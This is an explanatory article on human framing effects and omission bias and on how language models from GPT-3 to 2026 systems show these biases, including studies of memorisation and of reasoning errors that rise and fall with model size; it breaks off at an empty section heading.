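# Human-like framing effects and omission bias in the moral choices of language models as they grow

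## What framing effects and omission bias are, and how they are measured

A framing effect is a change in choice caused by describing the same options and outcomes in different words. Omission bias is a preference for not acting that persists even when the dilemma is changed so that inaction leads to the opposite outcome. Psychologists documented both in people during the 1980s and early 1990s by giving them short written dilemmas and counting how many chose each option. Since 2022, researchers have rerun many of these experiments on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Models learn from text that people wrote, so they might copy human habits of choice. Researchers still disagree about whether models copy these two habits more closely as they grow, and whether later training undoes the copying.

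### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that would kill 600 people if nothing were done. The students chose between a program whose result was certain and one that was a gamble. One group saw the results described as lives saved, and another saw them described as deaths.

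| Wording | Sure option | Gamble | Chose the sure option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain (152 students) | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 that nobody is | 72% |
| Loss (155 students) | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 that all 600 do | 22% |

Both rows describe the same two programs. If 200 of 600 people survive, 400 die, and the gamble has the same odds of the same outcomes in either row. Rewording a choice from what is saved to what is lost is called gain-loss framing. The framing gap measures its effect as the share choosing the sure option under gain wording minus the share choosing it under loss wording. Here it is 72 − 22 = 50 percentage points. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

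The gap can be positive even when most people choose the same option under both wordings. In an example from Kühberger's (2023) *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects*, 10 of 30 people take the sure gain and 3 of another 30 take the sure loss. The gap is 23 percentage points, but most people in both groups gamble. A report that a language model "shows a framing effect" can mean that the majority choice switched or only that the percentages differed, so readers need the raw percentages to tell which.

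### Why the wording changes the choice

Every program in the table saves 200 people on average. Under standard decision theory, a person may prefer either the certain 200 or the gamble, depending on how much they value each additional survivor, but the wording should not change their preference.

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, explains why people tend to choose a sure option when outcomes are described as lives saved but a gamble when the same outcomes are described as deaths. It holds that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, not as final states. The word "saved" sets the reference point at 600 deaths, so each survivor is a gain, while "die" sets it at no deaths, so each death is a loss. The value curve is S-shaped, flattening with distance from the reference point in both directions. Saving 200 people therefore feels more than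 a third as good as saving 600, so people prefer it to a one-third chance of saving all 600. Likewise, 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, so people prefer a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths to the certainty of 400.

In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated the value curve as $v(x) = x^{0.88}$ for gains and $v(x) = -2.25(-x)^{0.88}$ for losses. If people take the stated probabilities at face value, the sure option under gain wording is worth $200^{0.88} \approx 106$ and the gamble $\tfrac{1}{3} \times 600^{0.88} \approx 93$. Under loss wording, the sure option is worth about −439 and the gamble about −418. The preference switches to the gamble because of the curvature. The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion, the finding that losses weigh roughly twice as much as equal gains, but it multiplies both loss options equally and so can't affect which one people prefer. Tversky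 and Kahneman also proposed that people give moderate and high probabilities too little weight, which makes a certain gain more attractive and a certain loss less attractive.

Tversky and Kahneman called prospect theory approximate and incomplete, and it still is. Kühberger describes a 2023 test of four rival models in which most decision makers fitted some hybrid of them, and doubts that there is a single correct theory of the framing effect.

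### How large the framing effect is in people

Later experiments mostly found gaps well below 50 points. A 1999 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Kühberger and colleagues covered more than 40 studies modelled on the disease problem. On average, 63% of participants chose the sure gain and 41% chose the sure loss, a gap of 22 points. *Online panels in social science research* reported figures of 73.7% and 41.0%, a gap of about 33 points, for workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Roughly a quarter of those workers had seen the problem before, and the size of the effect did not depend on whether they had.

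Psychologists compare experiments of different designs by converting the results to Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference in units of the spread between individuals. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis of framing effects, with about 30,000 participants, gave *d* = 0.31. A 2018 repeat gave 0.52 after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results and leave out null ones. The rise is a little odd because such corrections normally lower an estimate, but two other datasets support the higher value. The Many Labs project, in which many laboratories ran the same experiments and pooled every result, got 0.60. A survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries got 0.61 on a closely related measure called *h*.

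The 1981 percentages, the most famous in the field, give an unusually large effect of 1.05 on the same measure. A study that compares a language model only with the 1981 students therefore uses a benchmark that most human samples would not reach.

The size of the effect also depends on details of the story, such as the number of people at risk. Shimizu and Udagawa (2011), in *How Can Group Experience Influence the Cue Priority?*, tabulate earlier experiments that varied this number. In one from 1995, the gap was 28 points with 600 lives at stake and only 6 points with six. Their own national survey found gaps of 14 points for 600 lives, 26 for 60 and 11 for six, so the gap did not consistently shrink as the number of lives fell. Experimenters often change the numbers when testing language models so that a model can't simply reproduce an answer from its training text, but this may also change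 the answer humans would give.

Another complication is that "200 people will be saved" doesn't say what happens to the other 400, while the gamble states both of its outcomes. Kühberger describes a 2001 experiment in which the sure option read "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die", and the framing effect disappeared. But that sentence mixes gain and loss wording, so it may have removed both the missing information and the framing. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, reports that the effect remains when both options are fully described in matching terms, so missing information is unlikely to explain all of it.

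The evidence for framing effects is weaker for moral judgments in general than for the disease problem. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and found *d* = 0.50 when separate groups saw the two wordings. Correcting for publication bias reduced this to 0.22. For the disease problem, 0.6 is a fair estimate because it is supported by large data sets that journals could not have filtered by result. For other moral dilemmas, the corrected estimate of 0.22 is safer.

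### Harm by acting and harm by not acting

Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron published the best-known experiment on omission bias in 1990, and *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) summarizes it. Participants imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children. Participants named the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate. A parent who cares only about the child's survival should accept anything up to 9 in 10,000. Most answers were well below that. Among the reluctant participants, the average limit was about 5 in 10,000, and some would accept no risk at all. Reluctance dropped sharply when the experimenters added that the vaccine would kill only children whom the flu would have killed anyway.

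Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, studied blame rather than choices. In their main story, a club tennis player, John, is about to play a final against the champion Ivan Lendl and knows that the house salad dressing contains an ingredient to which Lendl is allergic. In some endings, John recommends the dressing. In another, Lendl orders it unprompted and John says nothing. John's intention and Lendl's stomach ache are the same in every ending. Of 57 students, 37 (65%) rated the silence as less immoral than either recommendation, and one student did the reverse. In a second story, about a witness who either lies to the police or says nothing, the share was 68%. Most participants who made a distinction in the tennis story explained that John did less to cause the stomach ache by staying silent.

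A preference for inaction doesn't show omission bias if inaction is the better option, so Spranca and colleagues swapped the outcomes in a further experiment. In each case, a patient had an infection that could cause permanent brain damage, and the treatment that prevented this carried its own risk of the same damage. In half of the cases the risk was 20% without treatment and 15% with it, and in the other half the experimenters reversed the numbers. Someone who declines the treatment even when it is the safer option has omission bias, because minimizing harm can't explain that choice.

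On a scale from −100 to 100, participants rated inaction 16 points higher than action on average, but they usually still rated the safer option higher. In 19 of 144 comparisons (13%) they favored inaction although it was more dangerous, and in 3 of 144 (2%) they favored a treatment that was more dangerous. So in this kind of decision, people's omission bias is moderate, and the outcomes usually outweigh it. Refusing to act whatever the consequences is a stronger tendency than the one people show.

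Critics objected that vaccination is too loaded a topic to support a general claim, and that participants who read the endings side by side might be reacting to the contrast between them. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, addressed both objections by repeating the tennis and witness stories with 313 online participants, each of whom saw only one ending per story. Participants still judged harmful action more harshly than harmful inaction, with *d* between 0.45 and 0.47 for immorality.

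A drawback of the new design was that participants who saw one ending also rated the harmful action as more intentional than the harmful silence (*d* between 0.28 and 0.58), and it is reasonable to blame people more for harm they intend more. Spranca and colleagues had placed the endings side by side to prevent this. When they asked about intention directly, 33 people said that John's intention was the same in both endings, and 10 of those 33 still judged the recommendation worse. None judged the silence worse. So some omission bias remains when intention is equal, but only in a minority of people.

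The meta-analysis *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) estimated the average omission bias effect at 0.45 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77), on a scale nearly identical to *d*. It included only 21 samples, and tests for publication bias gave mixed results. The effect was stronger for ratings of morality and blame than for decisions, so a benchmark based on blame ratings will be too high for an experiment that asks a model what to do.

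### Invariance and human-likeness

Psychologists judge framing results against a standard called invariance, which holds that people should choose the same option whenever the descriptions are equivalent in every relevant way. In the disease problem, a person who takes the sure option under both wordings satisfies invariance, and so does a person who gambles under both. Researchers dispute whether every violation is irrational, but some clearly leave people worse off.

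Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions at once. In one, 84% preferred a sure gain of 240 dollars to a 25% chance of gaining 1,000 dollars. In the other, 87% preferred a 75% chance of losing 1,000 dollars to a sure loss of 750 dollars. Together, the two popular options amount to a 25% chance of winning 240 dollars and a 75% chance of losing 760. The two unpopular options amount to a 25% chance of winning 250 dollars and a 75% chance of losing 750, which is ten dollars better either way. Yet 73% chose the worse pair and 3% the better one. Another 86 people saw each pair already combined into a single gamble, and all of them chose the better one.

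Human-likeness is a different measure, of how closely a model's pattern of choices matches that of human participants. The table below shows three invented models that each answered the disease problem many times in both wordings, in a fresh conversation every time. The distance column shows how far a model's percentages are from those of the 1981 students, averaged over the two wordings. The last column gives the chance that a model picks the same program in two randomly chosen answers, one from each wording.

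| Invented model | Sure option, gain wording | Sure option, loss wording | Framing gap | Distance from the 1981 students | Same program both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 25 points | 50% |
| Human-like | 72% | 22% | 50 points | 0 points | 38% |
| Invariant | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 53 points | 100% |

The random model and the invariant model both have a framing gap of zero, so a small gap alone is poor evidence of consistency. A model too weak to follow the question can easily answer at random, as in the first row. The random model also scores better than the invariant one on human-likeness, because the 1981 students' answers changed so much with the framing. If a family of models moves from the first row to the second as it grows, it will look like progress to someone who reads only the human-likeness score, since the distance from the human answers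 falls from 25 points to zero, but consistency drops from 50% to 38%.

The third row can also mislead, because a model that always picks the option listed first would produce it regardless of the lives at stake. Careful experimenters therefore shuffle the order of the options.

### Model size, tuning and reasoning

A language model is in effect a very large formula containing numbers, called parameters, that are adjusted during training. A model's size is its number of parameters. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3, released a year later, had 175 billion. Companies now often keep the number secret, so outsiders guess at a model's size from its product tier, assuming that the more expensive version is larger.

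A base model has learned only to predict text. Given the disease problem, it may continue with an answer or with another exam question, so experimenters often skip the written reply and measure the probability it assigns to each option. Developers turn a base model into a chatbot through instruction and preference tuning, which trains it further on example answers and human ratings of its replies. A chatbot that answers straight away is a conversational model. A reasoning model is trained further to write out intermediate steps before it answers, and those steps may include the subtraction that shows 200 survivors and 400 deaths are the same outcome.

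For these reasons, comparing a small model from 2020 with a large one from 2026 doesn't isolate the effect of size. The old model may be a base model and the new one a reasoning model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that growth alone would raise the framing gap from 10 points to 40, and that tuning and reasoning training then cut it by 35. The experimenter would see the gap fall from 10 points to 5 and conclude that larger models are less prone to framing effects, even though size had increased the gap. The newer model has probably also been trained on more discussion of the disease problem, perhaps including papers on how older models answered it.

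A better test compares models of several sizes that one developer trained on the same text by the same method, ideally both before and after tuning. Commercial models in the same family meet this standard only roughly. Developers often train the smaller model partly on the larger one's output, so the two can differ in training data as well as size.

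## The disease problem put to language models, from GPT-3 to 2026

In 2022, two pairs of researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-3 for framing effects, one with the disease problem and the other with gambles over money. Both found that framing shifted GPT-3's choices in the same direction as it shifts people's, but in the disease problem the size of the shift depended heavily on the odds.

### GPT-3 in 2022

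Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, shortened Tversky and Kahneman's story to a few lines ending in "Answer: Option", so that the next word GPT-3 produced was its choice. They varied the number of people at risk from 60 to 6,000, and the share that the sure option would save from one-sixth to five-sixths. They set the gamble's chance of saving everyone equal to that share, so both options saved the same number on average. They also swapped the order and the letters of the options, which brought the total to 704 prompts.

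| Chance that the gamble saves everyone | Chose the gamble, "save" wording | Chose the gamble, "die" wording | Framing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below one half | 11.3% | 60.0% | 49 points |
| One half | 21.9% | 46.9% | 25 points |
| Above one half | 84.4% | 93.8% | 9 points |

The figures in the top row are averages over five different odds of the gamble succeeding, including the original one-third. GPT-3 gambled 45% of the time under "save" wording and 74% under "die" wording. This moderate, human-like gap combines a large framing effect at low odds with a small one at high odds. At one-third odds, the gap was almost the same as the 50 points found among the 1981 students. Once the gamble was more likely than not to succeed, GPT-3 usually took it under either wording, and the gap nearly closed.

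Jones and Steinhardt suggest that people might also gamble under both wordings when the gamble is likely to succeed, since it is then less risky. They didn't test any people, and prospect theory predicts otherwise. Suppose the sure option saves 400 of 600 people and the gamble has a two-thirds chance of saving all 600. On the theory's 1992 value curve, the sure option is worth about 195 under gain wording and the gamble about 186, so people should still prefer the sure option. GPT-3 may have leaned toward the gamble whenever success was more likely than failure, and the wording may have mattered mainly when it wasn't.

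*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022) found a smaller framing effect with money. One problem gave GPT-3 1,000 dollars and a choice between another 500 for certain and a 50% chance of another 1,000. The other gave it 2,000 dollars and a choice between losing 500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing 1,000. In both problems, the sure option leaves 1,500 dollars and the gamble leaves 1,000 or 2,000 with equal chances. GPT-3 assigned the answer choosing the gamble a probability of 52% when the text described gains and 62% when it described losses, a framing gap of 10 points.

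They also gave more than 13,000 other gambles to four sizes of GPT-3, and only the largest chose better than chance. If the smaller versions answered almost at random, they would show almost no framing gap, so a gap that grew with size among these early models would be weak evidence about framing.

### Chatbots in 2023

In *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, Talboy and Fuller (2023) gave the original disease problem to ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard in March 2023. Both chatbots took the sure option when the outcomes were worded as gains and favored the gamble when they were worded as losses. In August, ChatGPT-3.5 again switched with the wording, as did the newly added GPT-4, but an updated Bard chose the sure option under both wordings.

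GPT-4's explanations show why arithmetic alone may not remove the effect. Under gain wording, it correctly calculated that both programs save 200 people on average, then chose the first because its result was certain. Under loss wording, it correctly calculated that both lead to 400 deaths on average, then chose the gamble because it offered a chance of no deaths.

Bard's improvement is weak evidence that updates make models more consistent, because Talboy and Fuller report one answer per model, wording and date, and a chatbot can answer the same question differently on another try. Their prompts also asked the chatbots to imagine being human, so any resemblance to human answers may partly reflect that instruction. The loss version introduced its programs as the ones given to "a second group of subjects", a strong hint that the question came from a psychology experiment.

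### Six models and mirrored scenarios

In November 2026, Chandramouli and Gernand ran a far larger test, with 11,519 choices, in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*. They wrote four scenarios with different things at risk: 600 people in a disease outbreak, $600,000 in a reserve fund, 600 pieces of municipal equipment in a storm, and 600 hectares of forest in a wildfire. The safe option always kept one-third, and the risky option kept everything or nothing. The risky option's chance of keeping everything was one in three for the outbreak and the storm, and between 10% and 50% for the fund and the wildfire.

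In the original set, the outbreak and the fund appeared only in gain wording, and the storm and the wildfire only in loss wording. If a model were more cautious with lives and money than with equipment and trees, it would choose the safe option more often in the gain scenarios even if the wording had no effect. Chandramouli and Gernand therefore wrote a mirrored version of each scenario, with the same facts in the opposite wording. In the mirrored outbreak, for example, the safe option reads "400 people will die for certain". With both sets combined, every topic counts equally under each wording.

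Each model answered every scenario 30 times in fresh conversations, with the two options in random order. The table shows how often each model chose the safe option when given only the scenario, based on 120 answers per model and wording.

| Model | Safe option, gain wording | Safe option, loss wording | Framing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 points |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 points |
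| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 points |

The scenarios' topics can't explain these gaps, because every model had a gap of at least 23 points in both the original scenarios and the mirrored ones, which swapped the topics between the wordings.

Five of the six gaps are also larger than the 22 to 33 points that later human experiments on the disease problem typically found, though the comparison is rough because the stories differ. Chandramouli and Gernand gave the four original scenarios to 198 students, whose choices differed by 19 points between gain and loss scenarios when they had read little or no extra information. But the students never saw the mirrored versions and always read the gain scenarios first, so the effect of wording can't be separated from the effects of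 topic and order. As far as the evidence goes, the framing effect in these models ran in the same direction as in people and was mostly larger.

All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones were already in use at the time of the experiment. Chandramouli and Gernand used one of these newer models, Claude Opus 5.5, to write the study's paraphrases but did not test it. The six models also answered without writing out any reasoning, and reasoning models appear to be much less sensitive to gain-loss framing.

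### Why extra information narrowed the gap

In the rest of the experiment, each scenario came with seven information cards: cost, benefits, timing, reliability, worst case, side effects and who is affected. A model saw the names of the cards, picked up to two, three or four to read, and then answered. Each card had one line about the safe option and one about the gamble.

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
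|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |

The entries are framing gaps in points. They mostly shrink, but this may not mean that better-informed models care less about wording, because most of the details added by the cards counted against the gamble. In the outbreak, the safe program took effect immediately and had mild, well-documented side effects, while the gamble took about two weeks to work and had unknown side effects if extended to all 600 people. Only the benefits card pointed to an advantage of the gamble. The models mostly opened the worst-case and reliability cards, which repeat how likely the gamble is to fail.

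The models already chose the safe option 83% to 100% of the time under gain wording, so any further push toward safety could raise that share only slightly. It mainly raised the share under loss wording, which narrowed the gap. A model could be as sensitive to wording as before and still show a small gap, because the cards contained good reasons to avoid the gamble under either wording.

The cards also let a model read both wordings before it answered, if it opened both the benefits cards, which describe what each option keeps, and the worst-case cards, which describe what it loses. Some of the drop between the first two columns may also come from the change of format, since the models answered at once without cards but had to make a selection first with them. Separating these causes would take a set of cards that doesn't favor either option.

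Letting models read more cards didn't narrow the gap for all of them. GPT-4o-mini's gap grew from 36 to 66 points as the limit rose from two cards to four, even though the cards mostly favored the safe option. Chandramouli and Gernand had decided in advance that a gap below 10 points would matter little in practice. Of the 18 combinations of model and card limit, only GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two were reliably below that threshold.

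### GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1

Three of the six models come from OpenAI, and they allow the closest comparison by size in this experiment. With no cards, their gaps were 60 points for GPT-4o-mini, 41 for GPT-4o and 62 for GPT-4.1. OpenAI has not published the size of any of them, but GPT-4o-mini is the cheaper version of GPT-4o and presumably much smaller. Its gap was 19 points larger than GPT-4o's, and the tested versions of the two differ little in age, dating from July and August 2024.

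GPT-4.1, from April 2025, does not fit the pattern, because its gap is as large as GPT-4o-mini's. It is a newer model of unknown size, so its result could as easily reflect different training as a different number of parameters. The three gaps show that OpenAI's models do not always become less swayed by wording as they get newer or more expensive.

The raw percentages distinguish the models better than the gaps do. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 always took the safe option under gain wording, so their chance of choosing the same option under both wordings equals the percentage of safe choices they made under loss wording, which was 59% for GPT-4o and 38% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4o-mini had nearly the same gap as GPT-4.1, but it gambled 17% of the time under gain wording.

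Even the 19-point difference between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o is less certain than the confidence intervals suggest. The 95% intervals barely overlap (49 to 69 points for GPT-4o-mini, 32 to 50 for GPT-4o), but they cover only the variation between repeated answers to the same text. When Chandramouli and Gernand reworded the original scenarios while keeping the numbers and the gain or loss wording, the no-card gap moved by between 7 and 50 points, depending on the model. Including the reworded versions gives gaps of 67, 41 and 59 points, which puts GPT-4o-mini above GPT-4.1.

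The models differed far more when they had cards. With up to four cards, the gap was 66 points for GPT-4o-mini, 6 for GPT-4o and 4 for GPT-4.1. Perhaps the larger models made better use of what they read. But most of what they read supported the safe option, so their smaller gaps may show skill at weighing reasons more than indifference to wording. Not every large model had a small gap, since Llama 4 Maverick's was still 32 points.

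### Whether the models had memorised the problem

The disease problem and its results appear in many textbooks and articles, so a model might give the human answer because that answer was in its training data. Binz and Schulz raised this worry about GPT-3 and also found that trivial edits to famous problems could change its answers. In one classic puzzle, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the task is to say which ones to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. GPT-3 correctly chose A and 7, but when Binz and Schulz listed the same cards as 4, 7, A and K, it chose A and K.

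Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) compared original and edited problems more systematically in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* They tested Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of text. On the original framing problem, Jev took the sure option in all 500 answers under gain wording and in 485 of 500 under loss wording, a framing gap of only 3 percentage points.

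On the well-known version of the problem, loss wording raised the probability that Jev gave to the gamble by 34 points on average, from roughly 5% to roughly 40%, in line with the human pattern. Jev's choice would have flipped only at 50%, so counting choices alone would have missed nearly all of the effect. On an edited version, Jev took the sure option in all 1,000 answers, and loss wording lowered the probability of the gamble by 11 points, the opposite of the human pattern.

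The contrast was starker on another problem in the same study, about whether a person is more likely to have a certain occupation or to have that occupation and also belong to an activist group. The combination can never be more probable than the occupation alone. Jev was right in all 500 answers to the original problem and wrong in all 500 answers to an edited version.

Memorisation would explain both contrasts, but Imperatrice and colleagues say their evidence does not establish it. When they wrote 30 more problems about combined events, Jev was always right on eleven, always wrong on nine and inconsistent on the other ten. A model this erratic on new text could fail a particular edited problem without having memorised the original. The framing result also rests on a single edited scenario, so it gives good reason to distrust tests that use only the famous wording but supports little else.

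In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) distinguished between two things a model might have learned, the published text of the disease problem and the published finding about it. Bose gave gpt-oss-120B, a downloadable reasoning model from OpenAI, both the textbook problem and invented stories about logistics failures with the same structure. Some prompts named the framing effect, and others presented a routine task. The effect appeared only when the prompt named it, and it was then larger on the invented stories than on the textbook problem.

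If gpt-oss-120B had only been repeating memorised percentages, its gap should have been larger on the textbook problem than on unfamiliar stories. It seems instead to have learned how people behave in framing experiments and applied this to the unfamiliar stories once the prompt named the effect. This is one model, and naming the effect may itself have acted as an instruction to show it. Still, the result is a reason to check the prompts used in other experiments. Chandramouli and Gernand gave a weaker hint of the same kind by telling their models that they were participants in a decision-making study, and nobody knows how much of the 27 to 79 points would remain without it.

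Recall of the textbook problem can't fully explain those gaps, because they appeared in both halves of the design and three of the four topics had nothing to do with disease. It may explain part of the gaps that remained after the models had read the cards. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o then chose the safe option at least 97% of the time in every scenario except the outbreak worded in deaths, where they chose it 73% and 66% of the time, respectively. Without the outbreak topic, their remaining gaps were 3 points or less.

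That scenario is the closest of the eight to the loss version of the disease problem, so the models may have recognized it. They may also have reacted to the word "die", which appears in no other scenario. The two outbreak versions also aren't exact counterparts, since one states only that 200 people are saved and the other that 400 will die. Chandramouli and Gernand did not test these explanations.

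### Beyond the disease problem

Gain-loss wording also affects models' answers outside the disease problem. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, asked seven models for high-stakes advice and found that stating the same probability as a gain or as a loss changed the type of recommendation in 32.4% of cases. Most of these changes were to or from an uncertain answer.

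Other kinds of rewording can have even larger effects. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, asked 82 models to imagine a vote in which every living person must choose A or B. Anyone who chooses A survives, but those who choose B survive only if enough other people choose B. In one wording, choosing A meant survival and choosing B meant death if fewer than half of all people chose B. In the other, everyone would survive if more than half chose B, and those who chose B would die if more than half chose A. The models chose B in 4.3% of answers to the first wording and 68.8% of answers to the second.

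This is a framing effect in the broad sense, because the two texts describe essentially the same rules. They differ in whose survival they emphasize, which is not gain-loss framing, since both mention survival as well as death. The first emphasizes the reader's own safety, while the second emphasizes that everyone can be saved, so the reader has to infer that A is always safe. A model that read the second text literally might not have noticed that it had a risk-free option. The 64-point difference therefore shouldn't be grouped with the framing gaps from the disease problem. Wang and Zhang also had no human participants to compare it with.

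The effect varied widely between developers. The share choosing B rose by 100 percentage points in Mistral's three models, by 85 in seven versions of Llama and by only 10 in DeepSeek's three, a difference that could be due to chance. Claude models never chose B under the first wording and never chose A under the second, although they declined to give a clear answer in more than a quarter of cases. Wang and Zhang published only the totals for each family, combining old and new, small and large models. So even with 82 models, their results can't show whether the effect changes with model size or version.

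## Intuitive reasoning errors that grew with model size and then vanished

The idea that human-like biases grow with model size and later disappear comes mainly from a study of trick questions. In *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) tested 13 models on 200 such questions. The small early models mostly gave nonsensical answers, larger ones mostly made the same mistakes as people, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 mostly answered correctly.

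The study went through several versions. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) is a preprint that was revised in 2023. The journal version, *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023), used a new set of questions, limited the models to ten from OpenAI and also tested 455 people. The percentages therefore differ a little between versions, but the pattern is the same.

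### The trick questions

Of the 200 questions, 150 were variants of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each invite a quick wrong answer. In the most famous, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Research assistants wrote new variants so that models could not answer by recalling the published solutions.

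In one variant, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more than the rice cooker. If the rice cooker costs $x$, the food processor costs $x + 40$, so $2x + 40 = 200$ and $x = 80$. The GPT-3 model text-davinci-003 gave the tempting answer of $160 for the rice cooker, which comes from subtracting 40 from 200 without halving the result.

The other puzzles were of two kinds. In one, 2 cleaners take 2 hours to clean 2 rooms, and the question is how long 5 cleaners take to clean 5 rooms. The answer is 2 hours, though 5 is tempting. In the other, a patch of moss doubles in size every day and covers a rock in 264 days, and the question is when it covers half the rock. The answer is day 263, but many people halve 264 and say 132.

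The last 50 questions were semantic illusions, which contain a false assumption that is easy to miss. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people tend to say two, although the Ark was Noah's. Asked where whales have their gills, GPT-3 placed them "just behind their blowholes".

Hagendorff and Fabi sorted the answers into three classes. For the rice cooker, $80 is correct, $160 is intuitive but wrong, and anything else is atypical, including replies that miss the question. The main finding was that the kind of mistake changed as models grew from GPT-1 to GPT-3. Scoring answers only as right or wrong would have hidden this, because these models were nearly always wrong.

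### From nonsense to the human mistake to the right answer

The table gives results for nine of the 13 models on all 200 questions.

| Model | Correct | Intuitive but wrong | Atypical |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 1% | 3% | 96% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.5% | 14% | 83.5% |
| GPT-Neo | 16.5% | 20.5% | 63% |
| OPT 6.7B | 15.5% | 25.5% | 59% |
| BLOOM | 14% | 56% | 30% |
| LLaMA 7B | 6% | 63% | 31% |
| GPT-3 text-davinci-003 | 10.5% | 83% | 6.5% |
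| ChatGPT | 79.5% | 8% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 2% | 1% |

The first three models gave atypical answers 80.8% of the time on average. Intuitive answers rose to 56% in BLOOM and 63% in LLaMA. They averaged 84.5% across the three davinci versions of GPT-3, then nearly disappeared.

The davinci models made the same kind of mistake as humans, but more often. On the journal version's puzzles, text-davinci-003 gave the intuitive answer 80% of the time, while people gave it 55% of the time and the correct answer 38% of the time.

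The table is a poor guide to the effect of size. LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, gave slightly more intuitive answers than BLOOM, with 176 billion, and more than twice as many as OPT, which is about the same size as LLaMA. Different developers trained these models on different text, which evidently mattered a great deal. A better comparison uses four OpenAI models from one generation of GPT-3, named ada, babbage, curie and davinci from smallest to largest. Hagendorff and colleagues found that ada and babbage each gave intuitive answers to less than 5% of the puzzles, curie to 21% and davinci to 70%. This is decent evidence that size, or something that came with it, caused the rise.

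### Why a model must understand the question first

To answer $160, a model has to recognize that the question asks for a price, pick out the two relevant numbers, treat "more" as a cue to subtract, and subtract correctly. The weakest models showed less understanding than this. One puzzle described a colony of bats that doubles daily and fills a cave in 60 days, and asked when the cave would be half full. GPT-1 answered "a lot", and GPT-2 XL replied that the colony would take 60 days to double in size. Neither understood enough of the question to make the human mistake of halving 60.

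Even the small models' correct answers were mostly accidental. OPT solved 48% of the cleaner-type puzzles but only 4% of the bat-and-ball type and none of the doubling type. It tended to repeat numbers from the question, and in the cleaner-type puzzles the repeated number is often the answer.

The same idea appears in research on inverse scaling, where larger models do worse on a task. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) suggests that such tasks contain an easier "distractor" task whose answer is wrong for the real one. Small models can do neither task and answer more or less at random. Medium-sized models can do only the distractor, so they do worse than chance. The largest models can do the real task. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) adds that the distractor can be a necessary step in the real task, which matches the rice cooker example.

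Wei and colleagues tested four sizes of Google's PaLM, from 1 billion to 540 billion parameters, on eleven tasks that had shown inverse scaling in other models. As size increased, PaLM got worse and then better on six tasks, only got worse on four, and steadily improved on one. This comparison isolates the effect of size better than the trick questions do, because the models belong to one family and none was a tuned chatbot. It suggests that increasing size alone can make an error more common and then less common. But on several tasks the largest model was still no better than the smallest, and Wei and colleagues call the distractor explanation speculative because they ran no experiment to test it.

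Hagendorff and Fabi checked whether GPT-3 was failing because it lacked basic arithmetic. They removed the trap from each puzzle, for example by stating that the food processor costs $40 instead of $40 more, and text-davinci-003 then got 95% right. I would not rely on this check, because the right answer to the new puzzle is $160, the same as the wrong answer to the old one.

 A model that always subtracts would score perfectly on the new version without being able to solve the original.

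The semantic illusions provide a better check. Hagendorff and colleagues asked each model separately for the relevant fact, such as whether whales have gills, and counted an answer as intuitive only if the model got that fact right. Even so, text-davinci-003 gave the intuitive answer to 72% of the illusions.

### What made the errors disappear

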